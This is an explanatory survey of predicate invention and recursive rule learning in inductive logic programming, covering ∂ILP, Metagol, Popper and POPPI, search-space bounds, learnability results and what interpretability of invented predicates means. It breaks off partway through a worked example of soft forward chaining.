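# Predicate invention and recursive program learning in neural-symbolic systems, and how interpretable the learned rules are

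## Logic programs, invented predicates and recursive rules

In predicate invention, a machine learning system creates new named properties and relations to express what it has learned. The technique belongs to inductive logic programming (ILP), a branch of machine learning that produces logical rules, whereas most other branches produce large collections of numerical weights. Some ILP systems are purely symbolic and search through possible rules. Neural-symbolic systems combine logical rules with neural networks, or with the gradient-based training that neural networks use. Researchers who work on either kind often say they want rules because people can read them. That claim needs more argument when the learner has invented some of the predicates than when people supplied them all.

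### Facts, clauses and the learning task

A predicate is a named property or relation that is true or false of given objects. In mother(ann, bob) the predicate is mother, and the whole expression, which logicians call an atom, means that Ann is Bob's mother. An atom about particular objects that stands in a program without conditions is a fact. A clause, or rule, is an if-then statement with one conclusion (the head) and a list of conditions (the body). Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, introduce the notation with a rule about who is happy:

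```
happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", the comma means "and", and the capital A stands for anyone. The clause therefore means that anyone who builds Lego for a living and enjoys Lego is happy. A logic program is a set of such clauses, from which a person or a machine can derive facts.

An ILP learner starts from background knowledge B (facts and definitions it may use), positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻. In the Lego case, B lists the jobs and tastes of four people. Alice is the one positive example of happiness, and Bob, Claire and Dave are negative examples. The learner must find a set of clauses H, the hypothesis, that meets two conditions, where ⊨ means "entails":

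- B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺ (H is complete)
- B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻ (H is consistent)

"All Lego builders are happy" is inconsistent because Bob builds Lego and is not happy. "All estate agents are happy" is incomplete because it does not cover Alice, who is happy but not an estate agent. The rule above is both consistent and complete. Real data contain mistakes, so most systems relax these conditions and look for a hypothesis that covers as many positive and as few negative examples as possible.

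For programs like these, a simple procedure called forward chaining finds everything the program entails. It starts with a collection containing only the facts. In each round, it finds every way of filling in a rule's variables so that all the rule's conditions are already in the collection, then adds the conclusions. It stops when a round adds nothing new. The program entails whatever is in the final collection, and by the usual convention everything else counts as false. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) introduces ∂ILP, a system built around a numerical version of this procedure that chooses clauses by gradient descent on weights. ∂ILP allows only constants and variables as arguments, which guarantees that forward chaining stops.

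### Grandparents, with an invented predicate

Suppose the background knowledge contains only mother and father, and the examples are pairs of grandparents and grandchildren. A learner confined to the supplied vocabulary has to spell out every combination:

```
grandparent(X,Z) :- father(X,Y), father(Y,Z).
grandparent(X,Z) :- father(X,Y), mother(Y,Z).
grandparent(X,Z) :- mother(X,Y), father(Y,Z).
grandparent(X,Z) :- mother(X,Y), mother(Y,Z).
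```

That is four clauses and twelve atoms. A learner that can invent a predicate has a shorter option:

```
inv(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).
inv(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
grandparent(X,Z) :- inv(X,Y), inv(Y,Z).
```

Given the facts mother(ann, bob) and father(bob, cal), the first round of forward chaining adds inv(ann, bob) and inv(bob, cal). The second adds grandparent(ann, cal), with bob as Y, and no further facts follow. Both programs give the same grandparents for any family, but inv saves more clauses with each added generation. Defining great-grandparents would take eight clauses using only mother and father, but only one more clause once inv exists.

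Anyone who reads the two clauses for inv will recognise "parent", although no example mentioned parents and the name inv is only a placeholder. Readers can supply the concept themselves because the definition is short and uses predicates whose meaning is already clear. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the same program to show that, in a long list of rules, names like inv make it hard to work out what a predicate is for, debug the program or reuse the predicate elsewhere.

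### Even numbers, with an invented predicate and recursion

Evans and Grefenstette's example is the even numbers. The background knowledge has one fact about zero, zero(0), and a chain of facts about which number follows which: succ(0,1), succ(1,2), succ(2,3) and so on. The positive examples are even(0), even(2), even(4) and onwards, and the negative examples are the odd numbers. One solution is:

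```
even(X) :- zero(X).
even(X) :- even(Y), succ2(Y,X).
succ2(X,Y) :- succ(X,Z), succ(Z,Y).
```

Here succ2 is an invented predicate that means "plus two". The middle clause is recursive because its conditions include even, the predicate it defines. If the only numbers are 0 to 4, the program derives even(4) as follows.

1. From zero(0), the clause for zero gives even(0). In the same round, pairs of succ facts give succ2(0,2), succ2(1,3) and succ2(2,4).
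2. From even(0) and succ2(0,2), the recursive clause gives even(2).
3. From even(2) and succ2(2,4), the recursive clause gives even(4).
4. Nothing new follows, and the procedure stops.

The procedure never derives even(n) for an odd n. Deriving even(1) would require an even number two below 1, and there is none; deriving even(3) would require even(1).

The example is now standard, and *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* (2025) still uses it to introduce predicate invention. ∂ILP has to invent succ2 because of a limit on the shape of its clauses, not because the concept of evenness requires it. A person could write even(X) :- even(Y), succ(Y,Z), succ(Z,X) without the new predicate, but this clause has three atoms in the body and ∂ILP's clauses have exactly two.

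The examples do not require this particular invented predicate either. Cropper and Dumančić describe a solution in which Metagol, a symbolic learner, invents a different helper called even_1. Zero is even, a number is even if its neighbour satisfies even_1, and a number satisfies even_1 if its neighbour is even. The helper means "odd", and the two definitions are mutually recursive. Both programs classify the examples perfectly, but one learner invented a relation between two numbers and the other invented a property of a single number. Examples of the target concept do little to determine which auxiliary concepts a learner will invent, and this limits what people can safely infer from those concepts.

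### What invention and recursion buy

Much predicate invention, like writing helper functions, is meant to avoid repetition. This shortens programs, which makes them easier to find, since most ILP systems struggle to learn large ones. A learner can reuse an invented predicate within a single program, as when Metagol learns to drop the first four elements of a list by inventing a predicate that drops two and applying it twice. It can also add the predicate to its background knowledge and reuse it in the next problem.

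In these cases the invention is a convenience, because one can always "unfold" a non-recursive invented predicate, replacing each use with its definition, to get a longer program in the original vocabulary. But the learner may be unable to find the longer program. In *ADVENT*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) disguised poker hands as trains, with each card a carriage, and gave the ILP system Aleph three predicates: which carriages a train has, a carriage's shape, and its load number. Aleph, which cannot invent predicates, learned none of nine concepts such as "one pair" or "flush". When a language model proposed extra predicates and a logic interpreter checked them by running them on examples, Aleph found the correct rule in 80% of trials, averaged over seven language models. The data format also mattered, since Aleph learned six of the nine concepts without any invention when every card was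 in a fixed slot.

*The Appropriateness of Predicate Invention as Bias Shift Operation in ILP* (Stahl, 1995) proves that for some restricted rule languages, inventing predicates does not make a failed learning task succeed.

Recursion adds something that no amount of abbreviation can. Consider which points of a network one can reach from which others by following edges. Without recursion, a learner needs one clause for paths of a single edge, another for paths of two edges, another for three, and it has no answer for any path longer than its longest clause. Two clauses with recursion cover every length:

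```
reachable(X,Y) :- edge(X,Y).
reachable(X,Z) :- edge(X,Y), reachable(Y,Z).
```

On a triangle with edges from a to b, b to c and c to a, forward chaining first adds the three direct connections. The next round adds the two-step connections, such as reachable(a,c). The round after that adds reachable(a,a), reachable(b,b) and reachable(c,c), which means that each point lies on a cycle.

Evans and Grefenstette set ∂ILP the task of learning "lies on a cycle" from a graph's edges alone, a property they note is not definable in first-order logic. The solution defines a node X as cyclic if pred(X,X) holds, where pred is an invented recursive predicate and pred(X,Y) means "there is a path from X to Y". Pred can't be replaced by its definition, because the target is a property of one node, the recursion has to run over pairs of nodes, and unfolding pred would never end.

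### From inverse resolution to neural learners

*Machine Invention of First Order Predicates by Inverting Resolution* (Muggleton and Buntine, 1988) introduced an early ILP method for inventing predicates. Its system, CIGOL, ran resolution, a standard step of logical deduction, in reverse. When CIGOL formed a new sub-concept, it prompted a human teacher for a name. Knowing what an invented predicate means has therefore been difficult since the technique began, and this early system relied on a person to supply the meaning.

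For a long time afterwards, most systems did not invent predicates. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) compares five well-known older systems with four from the decade before the survey. It lists the older systems as having limited recursion and no predicate invention, and the newer ones as having recursion and "limited" invention, which usually requires the user to fix the permitted rule shapes or the number of arguments in advance.

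Neural versions developed separately. Evans and Grefenstette describe a 1999 proof by Hölldobler, Kalinke and Störr that, for a certain class of logic programs, a recurrent neural network can compute the results of forward chaining to any desired precision. A 2008 system by Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler applied this theory and could learn from examples, but there was no obvious way to extract the learned program from the weights. In the mid-2010s, several groups turned to networks whose weights attach to explicit clauses, so that the learned program could be printed. One of these, ∂ILP, could learn several recursive and invented predicates together. However, King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, counts the invention of concepts that a system's designers never specified among the central unresolved challenges of automated science.

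### Three meanings of "interpretable"

A claim that learned rules are interpretable may be about people, the trained model, or the world that the predicates describe. One kind of claim can be true when another is false, and different evidence is relevant to each.

Readability is whether people can understand the rules and use them correctly. ∂ILP learned to judge whether the digit in a left-hand image is smaller than the digit in a right-hand image, and on different runs it found different programs. In one of them an invented predicate is plainly "less than". Another run produced this program, shown here with its variables renamed:

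```
target() :- image2(A), pred1(A).
pred1(A) :- succ(B,A), pred2(A,B).
pred2(A,B) :- succ(B,A), image1(B).
pred2(A,B) :- succ(B,A), pred2(B,C).
```

The program is correct. The predicate pred2 builds a sequence of consecutive numbers upwards from the left digit, and target checks whether the right digit is in it. Few people would see that quickly, and Evans and Grefenstette call the solution "less human-readable". This is an informed opinion, but only trials with readers can measure how often people apply a program correctly to new cases and how long they take. Cropper and Dumančić mention a demanding standard of this kind, set out by Michie in 1988, which requires a learned program to be accurate and to make the people who receive it measurably better at the task. Cropper and colleagues state that people can easily read logic programs, mainly because logic resembles natural language, though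 they also cite an experiment with human participants. The resemblance is a fair argument that the notation is readable, but a much weaker one for a page of invented predicates with names like inv1, inv2 and inv3.

Printed rules are faithful if they give the same answers as the trained model they came from. This is rarely in doubt for a purely symbolic learner, because the program is the model. ∂ILP spreads its weight over many candidate clauses and prints those with a probability above 0.1, a threshold that Evans and Grefenstette describe as arbitrary. On clean data, the weight usually settles on a single definition, and printing it loses nothing. When the weight stays spread out, a clause with probability 0.09 is not printed even though it still contributes to the model's answers, while a clause with probability 0.11 appears beside the main one as if it were equally certain. A reader could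 understand every line of such a program and still be wrong about what the model will do. Faithfulness can be measured by running the printed rules and the model on the same inputs and counting the disagreements.

Concept alignment is whether a learned predicate is true of the same things as the concept people take it to express. In a further experiment, Evans and Grefenstette had ∂ILP learn which number each digit image represents while also learning the rule "is the predecessor of". The model learned to treat an image of n as the number 9−n and to use succ in place of predecessor. For example, it treats pictures of 3 and 4 as 6 and 5. Because the mapping reverses the order of the numbers, testing whether 6 is the successor of 5 correctly determines that 3 is the predecessor of 4, and the final answer is right every time. The rule built on succ is very easy to read, and its printed version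 may match the model exactly, but the predicate that appears to mean "this image shows a 6" is true of pictures of 3.

A reader can check what inv means in the grandparent program by reading its definition. A neural predicate uses a neural network to compute its truth value and has no written definition, so checking its meaning requires either comparing its output, image by image, with labels for the concept itself or proving that the training data allow only one interpretation. Accuracy on the final task cannot show that the network learned the intended concept, because the reversed digits give exactly the same accuracy as the correct ones.

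## How symbolic search invents predicates, and what has been proved about its cost

A learner that can invent predicates, rather than only combine those people gave it, must also decide when to invent one, how many arguments it should have, and how to judge whether it is worth keeping. Kramer posed these questions in 1995, and Cropper and Dumančić repeat them. Symbolic learners handle these decisions in several ways, and theorists have partly worked out what resources these methods require.

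### Running deduction backwards

Resolution, the deduction step that CIGOL reverses, replaces a condition in one clause with the body of another clause that defines it. Running the step backwards means starting from clauses that could be the result of a deduction and constructing clauses they could have come from. Suppose a learner has already found these two:

```
grandparent(X,Z) :- father(X,Y), father(Y,Z).
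grandparent(X,Z) :- father(X,Y), mother(Y,Z).
```

They differ only in the last condition. An operation known as a W-operator writes the shared part once, puts a new predicate where the clauses differ, and turns the differing conditions into its definition:

```
grandparent(X,Z) :- father(X,Y), inv(Y,Z).
inv(Y,Z) :- father(Y,Z).
inv(Y,Z) :- mother(Y,Z).
```

Resolving the first clause with each of the others recovers the original pair, but inv(Z,Y) or inv(X,Y,Z) would have worked too. In their short survey *Turning 30*, Cropper, Dumančić and Muggleton (2020) count this freedom in the number and order of arguments among the main weaknesses of early systems.

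Recursion can arise in much the same way. Suppose a learner has the clause reachable(X,Y) :- edge(X,Y) and a second clause for two-edge paths, reachable(X,Z) :- edge(X,Y), edge(Y,Z). It can treat the last edge as an instance of reachable and write reachable(X,Z) :- edge(X,Y), reachable(Y,Z). Resolving this new clause with the first recovers the two-edge clause, but the new clause also covers all longer paths, for which the learner has no evidence. Such generalisations need checking, so Muggleton and Buntine had CIGOL test them by questioning its human teacher, and also made it favour simple concepts.

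Inverse-resolution systems never came with a proof that they were complete, meaning that they would find a solution whenever one existed. Cropper and Dumančić attribute this partly to the lack of a declared limit on which programs the learner could consider.

### Metagol: proofs that fill in the blanks

Metagol gets its limit from the user, who supplies metarules. Two common ones are:

```
ident:  P(A,B) :- Q(A,B).
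chain:  P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B).
```

The letters P, Q and R are blanks for predicate names. Metagol tries to prove each positive example, first from the background knowledge and the clauses it has already built, and then by matching the example to the head of a metarule and proving the body. It records how it fills each blank, and once it has proved all the positive examples, these recorded choices are the program. If the program also derives a negative example, Metagol goes back and tries other choices.

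Cropper and Dumančić work through a case with a single example, f([i,l,p],p), which relates a list of letters to a letter. The background predicates are head, which gives the first element of a list, and tail, which gives the list without its first element. The only metarule is chain.

1. Metagol starts by allowing one clause and no new predicates. Head and tail can fill the two body blanks in four ways, and none of them proves the example.
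2. It then allows two clauses and one new predicate, f_1. Matching the example to chain leaves two things to prove, Q([i,l,p],C) and R(C,p).
3. Neither background predicate works as Q. Tail would make C the list [l,p], whose first element is l. Metagol therefore puts f_1 in the blank.
4. To prove f_1([i,l,p],C), it uses chain again and fills both blanks with tail, which makes C the list [p].
5. That leaves R([p],p), and head proves it.

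The result is a program for the third element of a list:

```
f(List,Item) :- f_1(List,Rest), head(Rest,Item).
f_1(List,Rest) :- tail(List,Mid), tail(Mid,Rest).
```

The new predicate, f_1, means "drop two elements". Metagol invented it because the proof required a predicate in that position. The metarule determines how many arguments f_1 takes, whereas ∂ILP needs a template that fixes the number in advance.

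The size limit also leads Metagol to invent predicates. At depth d, Metagol allows at most d clauses and d−1 new predicates, and it moves to depth d+1 only if it finds no solution. The grandparent program needs three clauses if Metagol invents "parent" and four if it doesn't, so Metagol finds the three-clause version first. With no limit on size, Metagol would add a clause for each new combination.

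For recursion, the user supplies a metarule in which the head's blank appears again in the body, such as P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), P(C,B). Filling Q with edge and P with reachable gives the recursive clause for paths. Because Metagol works backwards from the statement to be proved, such a clause can make it loop forever. Suppose a graph contains the earlier triangle, whose edges run in a circle through a, b and c, and an unconnected point d. To prove reachable(a,d), the recursive clause requires reachable(b,d), which requires reachable(c,d), which requires reachable(a,d) again. Checking reachable(a,d) as a negative example is enough to trigger this loop. Forward chaining terminates on the same graph.

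*Efficient predicate invention using shared "NeMuS"* (2019) mentions one safeguard: attaching ordering constraints to the metarules so that every proof terminates. A constraint might require each recursive call to move to an object lower in some fixed order. But at least one edge of any cycle must go up in that order, so such a constraint prevents the loop by ruling out some genuine paths.

Infinite recursion can also occur without cyclic data. Cropper and Morel (2021), in *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures*, found that Metagol recursed infinitely on almost every problem when they gave it a predicate for adding one to a number, because counting upwards never ends. They removed the predicate from all but one of their tasks.

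### When invention shrinks the search

Metarules make it possible to count the programs that a learner might have to consider. Cropper, Morel and Muggleton (2019), in *Learning higher-order logic programs*, prove that with m metarules, p predicate symbols and at most j conditions in a body, the number of programs with n clauses is at most

(m p^(j+1))^n

The proof is by counting. A metarule has at most j+1 blanks for predicates, one in the head and j in the body. Each blank can take any of p symbols, so one metarule yields at most p^(j+1) clauses and m metarules yield at most m p^(j+1). A program consists of n of these clauses.

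Invention increases this number by adding a predicate symbol, and often a metarule, which gives more choices for each clause. It also decreases it by reducing the exponent, which is the number of clauses. Which effect is larger depends on the task, as the two family relations show.

| Task | Without invention | With invention |
|---|---|---|
| Grandparent | m=1, p=3, j=2, n=4: 27^4, about 5.3 × 10^5 | m=2, p=4, j=2, n=3: 128^3, about 2.1 × 10^6 |
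| Great-grandparent | m=1, p=3, j=3, n=8: 81^8, about 1.9 × 10^15 | m=2, p=4, j=3, n=3: 512^3, about 1.3 × 10^8 |

Without invention, the symbols are mother, father and the target, and the only metarule is a chain of two or three conditions. Invention adds a fourth symbol and requires the ident metarule to define it. For grandparent, invention saves only one clause, which does not make up for the extra choices, and the search space becomes about four times as large. For great-grandparent, it saves five clauses, and the space shrinks by a factor of about 14 million.

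The bound is loose. *Meta-Interpretive Learning as Metarule Specialisation* (2021) points out that such counts let any symbol fill the head of a clause, although only the target and the invented predicates can go there. Correcting for this, and for ident having only one condition, gives 6,561 programs without invention and 64,000 with it for grandparent. For great-grandparent, it gives about 2.8 × 10^11 without invention and 2.5 × 10^6 with it. These counts are much smaller than the uncorrected ones, but invention still enlarges the space for grandparent and shrinks it for great-grandparent. Metagol searches only part of either space, because it builds only programs that help to prove a positive example.

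A smaller program space also reduces the number of examples needed to guarantee a good result. By a standard theorem, if a program fits at least (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) randomly drawn training examples, where |H| is the number of programs in the space, then its error is at most ε with probability at least 1−δ. For an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, the figures in the table imply that invention reduces the requirement for great-grandparent from 382 examples to 218, but raises it for grandparent from 162 to 176. These are worst-case guarantees, and learners often need far fewer examples. Metagol needed only one for the list program above.

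The search space shrinks further when the learner can pass an invented predicate to a ready-made pattern of recursion. Cropper, Morel and Muggleton's example is a program that decrypts a message in which every letter has moved one place along the alphabet. An ordinary recursive program with two conditions per clause needs seven clauses, most of which take lists apart and put them back together. With their system Metagol_ho, the program needs only three because it can use map, which applies a predicate to each element of a list. Map already contains the recursion, so the learner does not have to discover it, and the invented predicate decrypt1 only has to handle a single letter. By their formulas, the search space falls from about 4 × 10^20 programs to about 2 × 10^12.

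The size of the search space is no evidence about whether a person will understand an invented predicate, although some researchers have conjectured a link. The bound depends only on the numbers of metarules, symbols, conditions and clauses, so it would be the same if the learner replaced "parent" with an obscure relation whose definition was equally long. In the two family tasks, the invented predicate has the same definition and the same meaning to a reader, yet it enlarges one search space and shrinks the other. King observes that traditional methods of invention often produced intermediate predicates with no clear interpretation.

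### Popper: learning from programs that fail

Choosing metarules is hard without a rough idea of the solution. Too few may make the solution impossible to express, and too many make the search unmanageable. *Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) introduced Popper, a system that does not use metarules. The user declares which predicates may appear in heads and bodies and sets limits on size. A constraint solver then generates a program that meets the current constraints, and the logic programming language Prolog tests it on the examples. Each failure adds constraints on the next programs the solver may generate.

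Cropper and Morel illustrate the loop with the task of finding the last letter of a name, using a space of eight candidate programs. The positive examples pair "laura" with "a" and "penelope" with "e", and the negative examples pair "emma" with "m" and "james" with "e".

1. Popper generates last(A,B) :- head(A,B), which gives the first letter. The program derives neither positive example. Adding conditions to a clause can only make it derive less, so Popper discards two other candidates that consist of this clause with extra conditions.
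2. It generates last(A,B) :- tail(A,C), head(C,B), which gives the second letter. By coincidence that is right for both "laura" and "penelope", but the program also derives m for "emma". Adding clauses can only make a program derive more, so Popper discards two candidates that contain this clause alongside another.
3. It generates last(A,B) :- reverse(A,C), head(C,B), which reverses the name and takes the first letter. This fits all four examples, and Popper returns it.

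Three tests were enough for eight candidates. Avoiding tests matters more in realistic spaces, and two of Cropper and Morel's experiments involved about 10^6 and 10^16 possible rules. Cropper and Morel prove that this pruning never discards a solution. Because Popper tries smaller programs first, it returns a solution with the fewest literals, counting atoms in both heads and bodies.

Testing whole programs also makes recursion easier to learn. A recursive clause derives nothing until another clause supplies a base case. Systems such as Aleph build a program one clause at a time, so they need examples of both the base case and the recursive step. Popper tests the two clauses together and can avoid generating recursive programs that lack a base case. Programs can still loop when Prolog runs them. In their 2021 experiments, Cropper and Morel stopped each test after 0.1 seconds and counted a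 timeout as a failure, so a correct but slow program would also fail.

The original Popper could not invent predicates. Its extension POPPI, described in the 2021 paper, allows up to n−1 new symbols in a program of at most n clauses. The solver chooses how many arguments each symbol takes, and POPPI infers the arguments' types from how the program uses them. Every invented symbol must have a definition and appear in the body of some clause, which excludes pointless inventions. Another constraint orders the symbols and stops a predicate from calling an earlier one. As printed in the paper, this constraint lets an invented predicate call itself but not the target, so it rules out the mutually recursive definitions of "even" and "odd" that Metagol can learn.

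POPPI also learns a new kind of constraint from programs that derive no positive examples. Suppose a larger program contains a copy of such a program, and part of that copy neither uses the rest of the larger program nor is used by it. That part is then redundant. Cropper and Morel prove that a program with such a redundant part is never a smallest solution, so POPPI can skip it.

### What the POPPI experiments found

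The first experiment used a task where invention ought to help. A robot on a grid of 100 by 100 squares had to learn to move right k times, for values of k from 4 to 24, with "move right one step" as the only background predicate. For k = 16, POPPI learned:

```
f(V,Z) :- inv1(V,W), inv1(W,X), inv1(X,Y), inv1(Y,Z).
inv1(V,Z) :- right(V,W), right(W,X), right(X,Y), right(Y,Z).
```

Metagol was the fastest system when given metarules without recursion. It solved the same problem with four clauses, each doubling the distance, where a version that could not reuse invented predicates would need fifteen. POPPI also far outperformed Popper, but the comparison favoured POPPI. Without invention or recursion, Popper needs one clause with k conditions, and the settings allowed only five, so it could not express the longer plans. Cropper and Morel recorded those runs as taking the full two minutes. Adding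 a recursive metarule made Metagol perform badly, while POPPI did well with recursion. A second experiment, on finding the kth element of a list, gave similar results.

As with the even numbers, POPPI and Metagol solved k = 16 with different invented predicates, and here the difference comes from their settings. POPPI could use up to five conditions per clause, and its new predicate means "move right four times". Metagol could use up to two, and its three new predicates mean moving right two, four and eight steps.

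A third experiment measured how allowing invention affects accuracy and learning time when invention is not needed. It used ten list-processing puzzles, each with ten positive and ten negative training examples and 2,000 test examples. On every puzzle, mean accuracy was between 98% and 100% for POPPI and between 99% and 100% for Popper. Popper was usually faster, though POPPI was slightly faster on one puzzle, checking whether a list is sorted. Popper took 48 seconds on average to learn to find a duplicate, and POPPI took 91. Learning to compute a list's length took Popper 16 seconds and POPPI 25. The paper says the difference is always less than double, but it reports 0.2 seconds for Popper and 0.7 for POPPI on learning list membership.

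Metagol scored 50%, no better than guessing, on seven of the ten puzzles. When Cropper and Morel restricted POPPI to Metagol's metarules, it scored 50% on eight. Much of POPPI's advantage on these puzzles therefore came from not needing metarules, rather than from its search method.

POPPI still repeats work. While learning to move a robot right eight times, it may reject a program that applies a two-step invention and then takes two single steps. It will then test one that applies the invention between the two single steps, although both programs move the robot four squares. The experiments covered only invented predicates with one or two arguments.

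### Mislabelled examples and work since 2021

Popper's pruning is safe only when the labels are right. If someone had marked "a" as the wrong answer for "emma", the correct program would derive this supposed negative example, and Popper would discard that program along with every more general one. Wahlig's master's thesis, *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2021), presents Noisy Popper, a version that draws weaker conclusions from each failure. It handled mislabelled data better but ran more slowly.

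A later algorithm, MaxSynth, looks for the program with the lowest score. *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (2025) describes this score as the size of the program plus the number of negative examples it wrongly accepts and positive examples it misses. A program of five literals that gets three examples wrong scores 8, so it beats a program of twelve literals that fits every example. This scoring penalizes adding clauses just to fit a few mislabeled examples. It can also lead the algorithm to discard a rule that is true but rarely applies, if the rule has more literals than the number of examples it explains.

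Current versions of Popper also build solutions by combining smaller programs. *Symmetry breaking for inductive logic programming* (2025) explains that Popper saves any program that derives at least one positive example and no negative ones, then searches for the best combination of saved programs. This works well for rules that are useful on their own, but a recursive clause derives nothing without its base case, so Popper still has to find the two together.

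Researchers now use Popper inside larger systems. *HyDI* (2026), which combines deep learning with ILP to classify entries in a database of chemicals, uses Popper because it tolerates noise and performs well on large domains. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) uses it to learn rules for robot tasks, citing its ability to learn recursive programs and find the smallest ones. *Reason Popper-ly* (2026) uses it to learn a table of facts about which relation results from combining two others, which requires neither recursion nor predicate invention, and then uses the table to check a language model's reasoning steps.

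In *Teaching a Minimalist Machine to Discover Recursive Programs for Arithmetic*, Magiera, Wiebel-Herboth and Jäkel (2026) try to get recursion from as little built-in structure as possible. Their system has four simple patterns for facts and one for rules, which consists of a head and two conditions with at most three variables in total. The predicate being learned is itself a candidate for each condition, so the ordinary search includes recursive rules without needing a special pattern for them. If the system already has b predicates, it searches at most 81(b+1)² rules for the next one, or about 36,000 when b is 20.

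Starting with no background knowledge, the system learns to add using a helper, transfer_one, which moves one unit from the second number to the first. It turns (2,3) into (3,2), then (4,1), then (5,0), and a base case gives the first number as the answer when the second is zero. The system then learns subtraction, multiplication and division. But people chose every helper, named it, put it in the right place in the sequence and supplied examples of it. The helpers were therefore taught rather than invented, since an invented predicate appears in neither the examples nor the background knowledge. The search takes little computation because a teacher has already decided which concepts are useful.

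### Which recursive programs are efficiently learnable

A large search space does not prove that learning is hard, since a clever algorithm might avoid most of it. *Pac-Learning Recursive Logic Programs* (Cohen, 1995) identifies classes of recursive programs for which such algorithms exist. The learner proposes a program and receives either "yes" or an example on which the proposal and the target disagree. It must find a program exactly equivalent to the target, in time that grows polynomially with problem size. Cohen chose this strict standard partly because it is unclear how often an approximately correct recursive program would be useful. Any class that meets it is also learnable from random examples in the usual approximate sense.

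His positive results apply to clauses that meet three restrictions:

- **Determinate:** once the earlier conditions are settled, there is at most one way to satisfy the next, so Prolog never has to go back and try another.
- **Constant depth:** a fixed limit applies to how many steps separate any variable from the variables in the head.
- **Closed recursion:** the recursive condition introduces no new variables.

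The clause less_than(A,B) :- successor(A,C), less_than(C,B) meets all three conditions. Each number has one successor, C is one step from the head, and the recursive condition uses only C and B. Cohen proved that a single clause of this kind can be learned efficiently, even with several recursive conditions, as long as their number is fixed. A program that adds one non-recursive clause for the base case can also be learned efficiently if the learner can ask which examples are base cases.

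In a companion paper, Cohen showed that relaxing any of the restrictions in a natural way makes learning as hard as either learning arbitrary "or" combinations of "and" conditions, which was an open problem at the time, or breaking cryptographic schemes that experts presumed secure. The familiar definition of reachable already falls outside the learnable class on most graphs, because a point with two outgoing edges gives edge(X,Y) two solutions. These hardness results describe the worst case for whole classes of programs, so a learner can still find a particular program quickly. Popper, for example, learned a program for the last element of a list in about three seconds.

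Cohen's learnable programs have at most two clauses, both defining the target, so they cannot include an invented predicate with its own definition. A program for even numbers fits this limit if its recursive clause is even(X) :- succ(Z,X), succ(Y,Z), even(Y). The equivalent program with the invented predicate succ2 has three clauses, and the theorem does not cover programs of that form.

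## How gradient descent learns invented and recursive rules

Metagol and Popper consider one program at a time, and each program either passes or fails. ∂ILP runs all its candidate clauses at once and uses gradient descent to shift weight towards the ones that help produce right answers. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error, moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this thousands of times. This requires an error that changes smoothly with the weights, but a program either entails an example or doesn't, so Evans and Grefenstette rebuilt forward chaining from operations on numbers between 0 and 1.

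### The template and the candidate clauses

In ∂ILP, the user first writes a program template, which fixes the number of invented predicates, how many arguments each takes, and the number T of rounds of forward chaining. For each clause, the template also sets how many variables may appear in the body but not in the head, and whether the body uses only background predicates or must include a predicate that the program itself defines. The invented predicates are therefore present from the start, and training must learn their definitions, whereas Metagol introduces a new predicate when a proof needs one.

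∂ILP then generates every clause that fits the template. Each clause has exactly two conditions and contains no names of particular objects. If one condition is enough, the clause repeats it. ∂ILP discards clauses whose head contains a variable missing from the body, clauses whose head reappears in the body, and copies that differ only in the order of their conditions.

Each predicate has at most two clauses. Evans and Grefenstette point out that this doesn't limit what programs can express in principle, because extra clauses can always be moved into an invented predicate. But a predicate invented for this reason may not match any concept a reader would recognise. If "vehicle" needs three clauses, for cars, buses and trams, the program must contain a helper predicate that means "bus or tram", which exists only to satisfy the two-clause limit.

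Evans and Grefenstette give a small example equivalent to learning reachable from edge. The first clause may use only edge and no extra variable, so it has 8 candidates. The second may use one extra variable and must include reachable, so it has 58. Pairing one candidate for each clause gives 8 × 58 = 464 possible definitions, including the recursive one given earlier.

Some earlier ILP systems gave every candidate clause an on/off switch and had a constraint solver look for a setting that fits the examples. ∂ILP replaces the switches with real-valued weights, one for each pair of clauses that could define a predicate. A function called softmax turns the weights into probabilities that add up to 1. If W[j,k] is the weight for first clause j with second clause k, then

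prob(j,k) = e^W[j,k] / (the sum of e^W over all pairs)

A pair whose weight is 2 higher than a rival's is therefore about 7.4 times as probable.

Weighting pairs takes far more memory than weighting single clauses, which would need 8 + 58 = 66 weights here. Evans and Grefenstette tried weighting single clauses first and gave it up "with reluctance". On harder tasks it got stuck in local minima, settings that no small change improves even though much better ones exist. Two rules for the same predicate also overwrote each other's conclusions, which made programs with several clauses hard to learn.

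### One round of soft forward chaining

Every possible atom has a value between 0 and 1. Background facts start at 1 and all other atoms at 0. Each round updates the values in four steps.

1. **And.** The value of a clause's body is the product of the values of its two conditions. Conditions worth 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72.
2. **Ways of proving an atom.** A clause may prove the same atom in several ways, with different objects in place of its extra variable. ∂ILP takes the maximum over these, and then the larger of the results for the two clauses in a pair.
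3. **Weighing the pairs.** ∂ILP multiplies each pair's result by that pair's probability and adds them up.
4. **Merging with earlier rounds.** If an atom had the value x and the new round gives y, its new value is x + y − xy.

For a single atom A, with G(j,k) as the result of step 2, the last two steps are:

```
y     = sum over all pairs of  prob(j,k) × G(j,k)(A)
new A = x + y − x × y
```

In an example network, two routes lead from a to d, one through b and a longer one through c and then e. Suppose that partway through training, only two definitions of `reachable` still have nonzero probability. The correct one has probability 0.6 and the other has 0.4. The second clause of the incorrect definition is `reachable(X,Y) :- edge(X,Y), reachable(Y,X)`, which adds nothing beyond direct edges.

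In the first round, both definitions derive the direct edges, so reachable(b,d) and the other one-step atoms get the value 1. In the second round, only the correct definition derives the two-step connections, so reachable(a,d) and reachable(c,d) each get 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

The third round updates reachable(a,d) as follows.

- By the correct definition, the route through b gives edge(a,b) × reachable(b,d) = 1 × 1 = 1. The route through c gives edge(a,c) × reachable(c,d) = 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. The maximum is 1.
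- The other definition gives 0, because there is no direct edge from a to d.
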